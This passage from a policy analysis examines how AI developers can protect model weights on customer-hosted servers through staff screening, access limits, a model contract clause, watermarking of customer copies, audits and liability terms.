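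Screening can catch applicants who lie about their past, as well as impostors and people with relevant convictions. NPSA's *Employment Screening*, a guide from the British government's protective security agency, calls screening a "test of character" for this reason. An applicant who hides a dismissal for copying files is more worrying than one who admits an old conviction for fighting.

Assuming a basic check costs $100, checking six people costs $600, much less than a year's electricity for the server. Handling a bad result is harder, because the host may have to find other work for an engineer it trusts. A host with a works council may be willing to check only new staff. The developer should usually accept this, provided that unchecked staff don't work on the model unaccompanied.

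Confidentiality undertakings are cheaper still. Each person on the list would sign a page explaining that the model belongs to the developer, that copying it is forbidden even for testing at home, and whom to tell if a stranger offers them money for it. This would mostly stop careless or enthusiastic people and would do little to stop someone who had been bribed.

Employees may refuse to sign a page that makes them personally liable to a large technology company. The developer could instead ask them to make the promise to their own employer, with no mention of damages. This promise is harder for the developer to enforce directly, but most of the benefit comes from employees having read it.

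### Supervising people as they work

The contract could require two people to be present whenever anyone opens the server, which is the best protection against a single bribed technician. The two should preferably work for different employers, so they are less likely to share a manager or a grievance. The second person must also know enough to notice an unfamiliar device or a missing drive.

Suppose staff open the server 30 times a year for two hours at a time. Requiring a second person to be present would add only 60 hours of work a year, but some of those hours will be at night, for example when a fan fails. A customer with two IT staff would have to call both of them in or leave the machine off until the next day. Waiting is usually acceptable if the AI model summarises contracts. A factory that uses a model to monitor its production line would have good reason to refuse the requirement.

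The same principle can apply to remote work, with one person asking to open the folder that holds the weights and another approving the request. This would add little work, because administrators rarely need to open that folder once the model is running.

Session recording saves what administrators type and see while they are logged in. It deters people who expect someone to watch the recording, and it helps an investigator find out who copied a file. It rarely stops a theft, because the copying can finish before anyone reviews the recording. Writing a 140-gigabyte model to a drive at one gigabyte a second takes less than two and a half minutes. Session recording also doesn't capture a technician removing a drive by hand.

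The host must keep the recordings where the administrators can't delete them, and someone must review them. Elevate lists unreviewed logs among the common failures at banks. Reviewing every session would be expensive, so a host might review only those that touched the weights, plus a few others at random. Customers may refuse to allow recording because it could capture their confidential documents, or because employees dislike surveillance. In Germany, a works council has a say over technology that can monitor staff. If the customer keeps the recordings and lets an assessor view them after an incident, the developer never has to receive them.

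### Removing access the same day

NERC gives a power company 24 hours after dismissing someone to end that person's remote access and unescorted physical access. If someone moves to another job, the company must end their access by the end of the day after it decides they no longer need it. The company has 30 days to change any shared passwords the person knew for its most important systems.

These limits are a good starting point but too long for model weights, which a dismissed administrator could copy in minutes. The host should revoke an administrator's access before telling them they are dismissed, and change shared passwords at the same time. A day is reasonable for people who resign or change jobs on good terms, although they may have copied the model before giving notice.

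This term is aimed at resentful former employees, and it is hard to think of a good reason to refuse it. It mostly takes coordination, because the HR manager has to tell the IT department before the meeting. Companies still get this wrong. Elevate describes another failure, in which a former employee's account still works. The firm recommends linking the removal of access to the HR department's leaving process, so that nobody has to remember to do it.

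### Supplying the staff

The developer could instead require that its own staff, or those of an approved partner, run the machine. AWS runs the machines for Claude, and Google's air-gapped terms require Google to operate Gemini. The customer's administrators then have no legitimate reason to log in to the hardware, which stops most insiders at the customer. The risk moves to the operator's staff, but the developer can choose, check and dismiss its own employees.

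The cost of staffing depends on how much attention the machine needs. Keeping one person on site at all times takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and each works perhaps 35 after holidays. At an assumed $150,000 per employee, that is $750,000 a year for each site, and 200 sites would need 1,000 people. This is too expensive for one server in an office. Staffing is more affordable when a hosting firm keeps many customers' machines in one building, or when a partner's engineers look after the server remotely and visit only when something breaks.

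Many customers would refuse to have the developer's employees on site for reasons other than cost. A ministry that bought an air-gapped system to be independent of a foreign company doesn't want that company's employees in its server room. A local partner whose staff the developer has approved may satisfy both sides.

The stricter terms don't suit every product. If confidential computing keeps administrators from reading the weights, the host can skip recording their sessions and concentrate on people who open the machine. For an old model no better than one anyone can download, a cap, a signed page and same-day removal are probably enough. Supplying the staff is worth the expense only for a developer's most capable models.

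### Outsourced staff

Each of these terms is harder to apply when the administrators work for another company. The host doesn't hire them, may not know when they leave, and may have no say in who replaces them.

Staff turnover weakens a cap on the number of people with access. If an outsourcing firm assigns ten engineers to a host and replaces three each year, 19 people will have had access over a three-year contract, although the list never had more than ten names at once. Each replacement needs a check and a signature, and someone may forget to close the account of the engineer who left. The developer could also limit the number of new names each year, but a firm can't stop its engineers from resigning. A better approach is to make access expire automatically every few days unless the firm confirms that the person still works on the contract.

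A stolen identity is harder to spot when a support engineer works offshore, because the host can't easily meet them in person. The records available for checking also vary by country. The contract could let offshore engineers see error messages and performance data but not the files that hold the weights. When a repair needs deeper access, the offshore engineer would advise a listed person at the site, who would type the commands. This is slower, and it removes some of the savings that led the host to use offshore staff.

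Support teams that work in shifts sometimes share one administrator account to save time when staff change. This makes most of the other safeguards much weaker, because a recording shows what the account did but not who used it, and a dismissed engineer still knows the password. The contract should require individual accounts wherever the equipment allows them. For the few devices that accept only one administrator password, the host can keep it in a program that releases it to one named person at a time and changes it afterwards.

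A customer may hire an outsourcing firm, which hires a storage specialist, which sends a freelance engineer. The developer may never learn the names of the companies further down this chain. The PCI Security Standards Council calls such arrangements "nested" and suggests that customers cover them in their written agreements. In November 2026 the council published more guidance on dealing with outside providers, which Malone (2026) announced in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Understanding PCI DSS Third-Party Service Providers*.

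A flow-down clause can carry the developer's terms down the chain of outside providers, but only if each company remembers to pass them on, and a standard contract signed years earlier may not include them. The payment card industry has two useful rules for this. A company must keep a list of its outside providers and check at least once a year that they comply. If a provider fails to meet a requirement it has taken on, the company using it fails as well, which gives the company a reason to read the provider's contract.

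NERC similarly doesn't require a power company to investigate a contractor's employees itself, but the company needs a way to verify that the checks meet the same standard. Swift's 2022 guidance also let a bank rely on its contract with the contractor's employer. A model host could accept a signed statement from the outsourcing firm that it has checked its engineers, and ask to see the evidence for a few of them chosen at random.

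A developer could also ask to approve every subcontractor whose staff can copy the weights. This would reveal firms with a bad record and prevent subcontractors from being added without the developer's knowledge. Customers make similar demands of their own suppliers. Under European data-protection law, a supplier that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation before bringing in a subcontractor, and must pass on the same duties. The customer will still worry about delay, especially if the developer could block an urgent repair. Most of that worry would ease if the contract gave the developer ten working days to object, treated silence as approval and exempted escorted visitors.

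Large suppliers may refuse to have their staff checked. A company with one server can't persuade Dell to rewrite the contracts of its repair engineers. It is more practical for the company to escort these engineers, keep any drives they remove, and require checks only for people who work on the system without an escort.

### A model clause

The wording below combines the cheaper terms. It assumes that the host's staff can read the weights, as they can on a server without confidential computing.

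> **People with access to the Model.** "Unsupervised Access" means the ability to copy the Model's weights, use the keys that decrypt them, or open the hardware that holds them, without a second person watching.
>
> (a) The Host will give Unsupervised Access to no more than eight people at a time, and will keep a list of their names, employers and duties.
>
> (b) Before adding anyone to the list, the Host will check their identity face to face, their work history for the past five years and, as far as the law allows, any criminal convictions relevant to the work. If the law prevents a check, the Host will record the reason.
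>
> (c) A person on the list will escort anyone else who needs to touch the hardware. Emergency services may enter without an escort.
>
> (d) The Host will end a dismissed person's access before they learn of the dismissal, and anyone else's by the end of their last day on the work.
>
> (e) These duties cover everyone with access, whoever employs them. The Host will put the same duties in its contract with each firm that supplies such people, and will be liable for that firm's failures as if they were its own.

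The clause is under 200 words and doesn't require the developer to see anyone's criminal record. It needs a separate term on inspection, since otherwise a host could sign it and do nothing.

### Testing the clause on a bank

A hypothetical European bank runs a closed model on its own servers to search internal documents, and an outsourcing firm manages the servers. Two of the bank's employees and seven of the firm's engineers in the same city have administrator rights. Twelve more engineers provide night support from another country and share one account. Four people in a different department run the backups, which include the model's files. Altogether, 25 people can copy the weights.

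Part (a) requires the bank to end access for 17 of them. The backup staff are the easiest to remove, because the bank can leave the model out of its backups and get another copy from the developer if needed. The night team can keep watching for faults without being able to open the files. If the document search fails at two in the morning, the bank can wait until seven to fix it. This leaves nine people, so one of the local engineers also has to give up access. These changes remove more than two-thirds of the people who could leak the model, before the bank does any background checks.

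Part (b) may require little extra work if the same engineers also look after the bank's Swift servers, because the firm may already have screened them to a similar standard. Swift only recommends screening, so the bank can't assume this, but it does have experience of getting evidence from the firm. *What is SWIFT Security Control 2.8*, by the assessment company Schellman, explains that a bank remains responsible for critical Swift work it outsources. The bank can use the firm's earlier assessment, include the firm in its own, or ask for a copy of the firm's independent report, and it could extend any of these to the model's servers.

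Part (c) works well when the manufacturer sends an engineer to replace a broken drive. A bank employee goes with the engineer and watches, but nothing in the clause stops the engineer from leaving with the old drive. The developer should add a sentence requiring the bank to keep or destroy failed drives. Manufacturers commonly sell this option because banks want it for their own data.

Part (d) causes the most trouble. If the outsourcing firm dismisses an engineer at nine in the morning and disables the engineer's login, but doesn't tell the bank until four in the afternoon, the engineer's pass to the bank's server room still works in the meantime. The bank has then broken the clause for seven hours without knowing it. Only the bank is in a position to make the firm call before the dismissal meeting, which is a reason to hold it responsible even though that seems harsh. The bank could also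 issue passes that expire each evening unless the firm renews them, which would limit the damage if the firm forgot to call.

Part (e) may be expensive while the bank's current outsourcing contract is in force. If that contract has two years left, the firm can charge for any change or refuse to make it. The developer could give the bank until the contract is renewed to comply, provided that a bank employee supervises the firm's engineers whenever they work on the model.

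The clause would not stop one of the eight people on the list, such as a local engineer with a clean record and a signed promise, from logging in alone and copying the weights for a buyer. The bank could prevent this by requiring one of its own employees to approve any session that opens the model's files. If the model is valuable enough to attract such a buyer, the developer should pay for this approval, perhaps through a lower licence fee.

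### Would customers choose a supplier that asks for less?

Some customers would reject further personnel safeguards. None of the published contracts from Google, Mistral or Cohere requires background checks, so a developer that introduced them alone would give its competitors an easy selling point. Customers can also download an open model, whose developer doesn't care who runs the server. A small company that wants a model to sort invoices has little reason to accept a list of duties for slightly better answers.

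The examples from other industries don't fully answer this objection, because the customers there have few alternatives. A bank can't easily leave Swift, a shop needs to accept cards, and a power company can't choose another regulator. A single AI developer doesn't have that kind of power over its customers, and even Swift, which does, has left staff screening optional.

However, the objection applies mainly to terms that burden customers. No sensible company would change supplier to avoid closing a former employee's account on time. Many large customers also impose similar duties on their own contractors. *Updated outsourcing and third-party risk management* (2026) confirms that the Bank of England expects payment-system operators to have written agreements for important outsourcing. Companies that already have such rules mostly have to add the model to the systems those rules cover.

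AWS's arrangement with Anthropic also suggests that customers will accept much stricter conditions to get a model they want. Several large companies are interested even though only AWS staff may operate the machines. It's too early to know how many will sign, though, and these customers get someone else to run the machines in exchange for giving up control, whereas a background check gives the customer nothing in return.

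A shared standard would answer the objection more fully. GSMA's *SAS-UP Standard* (2024) gives mobile operators one set of requirements that auditors can apply consistently to every supplier. According to Discover Global Network's *Card Production Vendor Compliance*, companies that make Discover cards must meet a common industry standard, and the banks that issue the cards can choose any maker that complies. If Google, Cohere, Mistral and AWS adopted the same minimum terms for hosts, a customer couldn't avoid those terms by switching developers, and a hosting firm would need one inspection instead of four. The developers would have to take care over competition law, and an independent body would be better placed than they are to write the standard.

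The developers wouldn't have to make everything compulsory at once. According to *Understand Controls*, Swift introduces new controls as advice and gives banks up to 18 months to prepare for changes. A standard for model hosts could begin by requiring a cap, signed undertakings, same-day removal and flow-down, and recommending screening. Developers could then make screening compulsory for their newest models, which would do the most damage if lost and are the hardest for customers to replace with free ones.

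## Can a developer detect a breach and enforce the contract?

A developer can probably trace a published copy of its weights to the customer that received it, but it may never learn of a copy that a thief keeps secret. If it discovers a leak, it can cut off the customer and sue, although a lawsuit cannot undo the leak. Google's usual terms cap a careless customer's liability at one year's fees, while the terms that Mistral and Cohere publish for customers of their partners set no cap.

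### How the developer would find out

The host is best placed to notice a theft, because it has the access logs and door records. But it has reasons not to report one. For example, Google can suspend a customer's use of its models immediately after a breach of the security clause, and Mistral's direct customers must pay for the steps Mistral requests after an incident.

A host may be especially reluctant to report a missing drive that might only be misplaced. A developer could encourage such reports by promising not to suspend a host that reports within a day and cooperates.

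If the host doesn't report a breach, the developer has to rely on audits or on the copy appearing in public, as the miqu files did, to detect it. The developer may never learn of a private sale.

### How a watermark identifies the customer

A watermark is a small, deliberate change to the weights that is different in each customer's copy. Mistral AI tells partner customers who receive weights that it uses watermarking to keep each model traceable, but doesn't describe the method. Cohere reserves the right to build in ways of verifying or preventing unauthorised use, which could include a watermark. Google doesn't mention watermarks in its air-gapped terms.

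Retraining a model for every customer would be expensive. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, propose a cheaper method for models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. In its standard form, the method has three steps:

1. The developer trains 64 small sets of changes to the weights. Each set represents one of four symbols at one of 16 positions in an identifier.
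2. For each customer, the developer picks one symbol per position and merges the 16 matching sets into that customer's copy.
3. To read the identifier later, the developer gives the suspect model 16 secret phrases, one per position. Each phrase makes the router choose an expert that represents the customer's symbol.

Ordinary prompts don't contain the phrases, so the model should respond to them almost as before. Sixteen positions, each holding one of four symbols, allow 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, identifiers. For the two models that Liu and colleagues timed, the training took one to two hours on a single GPU, and marking each new copy took a few seconds.

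A developer that has the leaked files can also search them directly for the merged changes. If it can only send prompts to a service it suspects of running a stolen model, it can infer the identifier from the answers. Liu and colleagues did this with 128 prompts per copy and recovered the complete identifier in 234 of 240 trials. Unmarked models produced no false matches.

### Quantisation and fine-tuning

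A thief may alter the weights before publishing them, either to remove the watermark or to make the model easier to run. Liu and colleagues quantised marked models to four bits per weight, a quarter of the usual size, and could still read every identifier from the files. Using only the models' answers, they read at least 84% of the identifier symbols correctly, or about 13 of the 16. An unrelated customer's identifier would match about four by chance, so 13 matches should usually be enough to pick out one customer among 200.

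Their test of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, is less convincing. They could still read at least 98% of the symbols afterwards, but the simulated thief trained for only 300 steps, with two examples in each. *OpenStamp* (2026) describes a longer test on Meta's Llama-2-7B, with 2,500 steps and about 60 million tokens (words or parts of words), which weakened every watermark tested. Those watermarks leave a pattern in the text a model writes and don't identify customers, so they may be easier to remove. Even so, the customer watermark needs an equally long test before a developer relies on it.

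Two other methods also held up well. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* describes a signature spread across randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model, and fine-tuning barely weakened the signature. *EmbTracker* (2026) presents a watermark for models trained jointly by several organisations that remained traceable after fine-tuning and quantisation. In all these studies, the inventors tested their own watermarks, and an attacker with more time and money might be better at removing them.

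A thief with copies from several customers could also average them to obscure the identifiers. With 1,000 customers and the standard identifier, Liu and colleagues could name every customer whose copy was used when up to eight copies were averaged. An administrator at one host normally has only one copy, but an outsourcing firm that works for ten hosts might be able to get ten.

Marking a model can make it slightly worse. The marked models kept 96.9% of their accuracy on average, but one model's score on a programming test fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. A developer might accept this loss for an old model but not for its best one.

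### What the watermark can't show

The watermark identifies the customer, not the person who copied the files. If 15 administrators had access to the files, the developer would need the host's logs to narrow down who copied them. The developer could also give each site, or even each server, a differently marked copy, which would take only a few more seconds per copy.

The watermark also doesn't prove that the host did anything wrong. A hacker or a courier might have taken the files. The host could also point out that the developer's own staff might have leaked them, since the developer can make a copy with any customer's mark. To answer this, the developer needs records of who made, stored and delivered each copy, much like the custody records Google asks its customers to keep.

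A watermark is also useless while the copy stays secret, because the developer has no files to examine and no service to query. It therefore works better against enthusiasts and careless resellers than against spies.

### What an audit can show about staff

Hosts have time to prepare for an audit. Mistral AI gives direct customers about two weeks' notice and reseller customers about six, while Cohere gives ten days. Cohere, unlike Mistral, doesn't limit itself to one audit a year. Both companies keep the right to audit for a year after the contract ends, which helps them check that the customer has deleted the model.

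These audits seem designed mainly to catch customers who use more than they pay for. When Mistral finds unauthorised use, it can charge the missing fees or order the customer to destroy the copies. In its 2024 terms for the air-gapped system, Google likewise asked customers to report how much they used each piece of software. An auditor who looks only at usage will learn little about the people in the server room.

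An auditor with a wider brief could still check the records that machines make automatically. In two weeks a host can close old accounts and tidy the visitors' book, but these records are harder to alter. The auditor could compare the date each administrator left with the date their account closed and the last time their door pass worked. A three-week gap would show up even if the host had fixed the problem before the visit.

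Audits are much better at finding repeated breaches than single ones. Suppose staff open the server 30 times a year, the contract requires a second person each time, and the auditor examines ten of those occasions at random. If the technician worked alone on six of the 30, the auditor has about a 93% chance of finding at least one of the six. If the technician worked alone only once, on the day he or she copied the weights, the chance is one in three. Even then, the record would show only that the second person was missing, and the auditor would have no right to search the place where the copy was kept.

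An air gap makes it harder for a developer to monitor a server during the months between visits. A connected server can keep reporting to the developer, but Google Cloud describes its air-gapped racks as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity", so the logs stay in the building. This matters less for Gemini, because Google must operate the model and its operators can presumably read the logs on site. Cohere and Mistral have no such staff at a customer's isolated server.

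The host could send its access logs to the developer once a month, perhaps on the portable drives that staff already use for updates. The developer might then notice unusual copying within weeks. A ministry would want to remove confidential details first, and the developer would have to trust whoever removed them.

### Suspension and deletion

All three companies can suspend a customer. Mistral AI can do so whenever continued use could cause harm, and Cohere can order its reseller to cut off a client that uses its products without permission. If the model runs on an isolated machine, though, the developer can only tell the customer to stop using it, unless the system can shut itself down. Suspension also doesn't stop a thief from running a stolen copy.

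Ending the contract can take longer, since Mistral's partner customers have 30 days to fix a serious breach and Cohere's clients have 14. It is unclear how a customer would fix a leak, because dismissing the thief and tightening security doesn't recover the weights.

Mistral or Cohere may receive a certificate of deletion when a contract ends, but it is weak evidence that no administrator took a copy home. The manager who signs it probably relies on what the administrators report, and one of them may have taken the copy. The certificate does discourage the company hosting the model from quietly keeping it, because a knowingly false certificate could amount to fraud, and Mistral's partner terms don't limit liability for fraud.

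### Injunctions and trade secrets

An injunction is a court order that could forbid someone to use or share the weights, with fines or prison for disobeying it. Cohere requires most lawsuits to take place in Toronto but lets itself seek an injunction in any appropriate jurisdiction, which is sensible because a thief may live abroad. Google's standard cloud terms also preserve its right to seek one. An injunction works best against a competitor or former employee whose address is known and who has not yet passed the files on. It is of little use against thousands of anonymous people who have already downloaded them.

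The developer usually has no contract with the thief, so it needs another legal basis for a claim, most obviously trade-secret law. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and an EU directive from the same year protect information that is valuable because it is secret, provided its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer could sue under these laws both the administrator who copied the weights and a buyer who knew or should have known that they were stolen. In extraordinary cases, a US court can order the seizure of a drive without warning the person who has it.

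Developers must show that they took reasonable measures to protect their secrets, which gives them a reason to ask hosts for more safeguards even if those safeguards never catch anyone. A defendant would argue that a company can't have valued its secret highly if it sent the weights to 200 buildings and never asked who ran the servers. Mensch's remark that Mistral had distributed its leaked model "quite openly" would be awkward for Mistral in such a case.

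Courts don't expect perfect security, however. Google's limits on access and Mistral's written confidentiality agreements would probably be strong evidence of reasonable precautions. Cohere's case is weaker because it leaves security to the client, though its confidentiality clause would help. Courts also consider the value of the secret. A locked cabinet may be reasonable protection for a customer list but inadequate for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

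Once stolen weights are published for anyone to download, they are no longer secret in any ordinary sense, and the developer may have no trade-secret claim against people who had no part in the theft. It can still sue the thief, who is the person least able to pay.

### Who bears the loss

The table compares liability under three published agreements. The Google agreement is its master agreement for US public bodies, and Google's standard cloud terms follow the same pattern. Google wrote neither document specifically for the air-gapped system, so customers of that system may have different terms. For Mistral's direct customers, the liability rules would be in their main agreement.

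| | Google, US public bodies | Mistral, through a partner | Cohere, through a reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on what the customer owes | 12 months' fees | None | None |
| Limit on what the vendor owes | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Can the vendor claim lost profits? | Only where an exception applies | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Main exceptions to the limits | Infringing intellectual property; fraud | Breach of licence or confidentiality; fraud | None listed |
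| Care the customer must take of secrets | Reasonable care | At least the care a reasonable person would take | Must keep them confidential |

Google's liability limit doesn't apply when one side infringes the other's intellectual property rights, which include trade secrets, so a host that sold Gemini's weights would lose its protection. But a host that had only failed to supervise a technician could argue that only the technician infringed Google's rights. If a court agreed, the host would owe at most a year's fees, and Google couldn't claim for lost sales.

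Mistral AI's partner terms limit only Mistral's liability, and they do not limit either side's liability for a breach of confidentiality. A customer that carelessly leaked the weights could therefore owe Mistral the whole loss.

Cohere's agreement has a similar effect, though less obviously. The client's indemnity, its promise to cover certain losses, applies only to claims that other people bring against Cohere, not to Cohere's own loss from a leak. But Cohere can still sue for breach of the confidentiality clause, and the agreement limits only Cohere's liability. The client also can't easily defend itself by showing that it was careful, because the clause simply requires it to keep the products confidential.

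A host might argue that it isn't responsible for an employee who deliberately turned against it. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the supermarket chain Morrisons, after an internal auditor with a grudge published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. But that case concerned an employer's general responsibility for its staff, and a host that has promised the developer it will protect the weights would find this argument harder to make.

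Suppose a host pays $500,000 a year for a model, an outsourced engineer steals the weights, and the developer loses $100 million. Under Google's pattern, a careless host would pay at most $500,000, or 0.5% of the loss. Under Mistral's or Cohere's terms, the host could owe the full amount, but a host with only $20 million would go bankrupt, and the developer would not recover the other $80 million. The host could try to recover some of this from the outsourcing firm, whose own contract probably limits its liability too.

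The developer would also have to prove the $100 million loss. It still has the model and can keep selling it, so the loss is mostly missed sales, which are hard to estimate.

An engineer who owed $100 million could never repay it. US federal law generally lets ordinary creditors take no more than a quarter of a person's take-home pay. An engineer who takes home $75,000 a year would therefore pay at most $18,750 a year and need more than 5,000 years to clear the debt. Even full repayment would leave the stolen copy working as well as before. The threat of prison probably matters more to an employee than the threat of a lawsuit.

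### Does liability make hosts more careful?

The prospect of paying could still persuade a host to supervise its staff. How strongly depends on the limit. In the earlier example, a host with 15 administrators had about a 0.15% chance of a leak each year. Suppose the developer discovers half of all leaks and traces them to the right host. With no limit, and enough money to pay, the host's expected cost is:

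0.0015 × 0.5 × $100,000,000 = $75,000 a year

With a limit of $500,000, it is:

0.0015 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $375 a year

Halving the risk would save the first host $37,500 a year, enough to pay for a good deal of supervision. It would save the second host less than $200 a year, so even $600 of background checks would take more than three years to recoup. These figures are assumptions, and few managers would do this calculation, but lawyers do notice unlimited liability and ask what the company is doing about it.

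Unlimited liability also has drawbacks for the developer. Customers with good lawyers will negotiate a limit or buy from a competitor. A host that discovers a leak and could owe $100 million for it has a strong reason to hide it, which is a serious problem when the developer depends on the host to report leaks. Lower liability for hosts that report promptly would reduce the incentive to hide them.

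Agreed damages may work better. The contract fixes these sums in advance, so the developer doesn't have to prove its loss. A contract could require the host to pay $10,000 if it let technicians open the server alone, whether or not anything leaked. With a 93% chance that an audit finds the six unsupervised visits described above, the expected charge is about $9,300, roughly 25 times the $375 the second host expects to pay for a leak. The host can also avoid the charge by following the rule.

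The developer must be able to defend the amount of damages set in the contract. American courts generally enforce agreed damages that are a reasonable estimate of the harm and reject those meant as a punishment. French judges can reduce a clearly excessive sum, and French law governs Mistral's partner terms outside the United States. Charges of a few thousand dollars for each failure would be easier to defend than a $100 million charge for a leak.

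Insurance could ensure that a small host has some money to pay damages. In its agreement with US public bodies, Google promises to carry at least $2 million of cyber insurance itself and requires none from the customer. A developer could require the same amount from hosts, and an insurer might insist on better staff controls before selling a policy. But insurance also gives the host less reason to be careful, unless the host has to pay the first part of any claim. The developer would need to read the policy closely, because insurers often exclude deliberate acts or the loss of trade secrets. Even if it paid in full, a $2 million policy would cover only 2% of a $100 million loss. To cover a loss that large, the developer would have to take out its own insurance on the weights, if it could find an insurer willing to value them.
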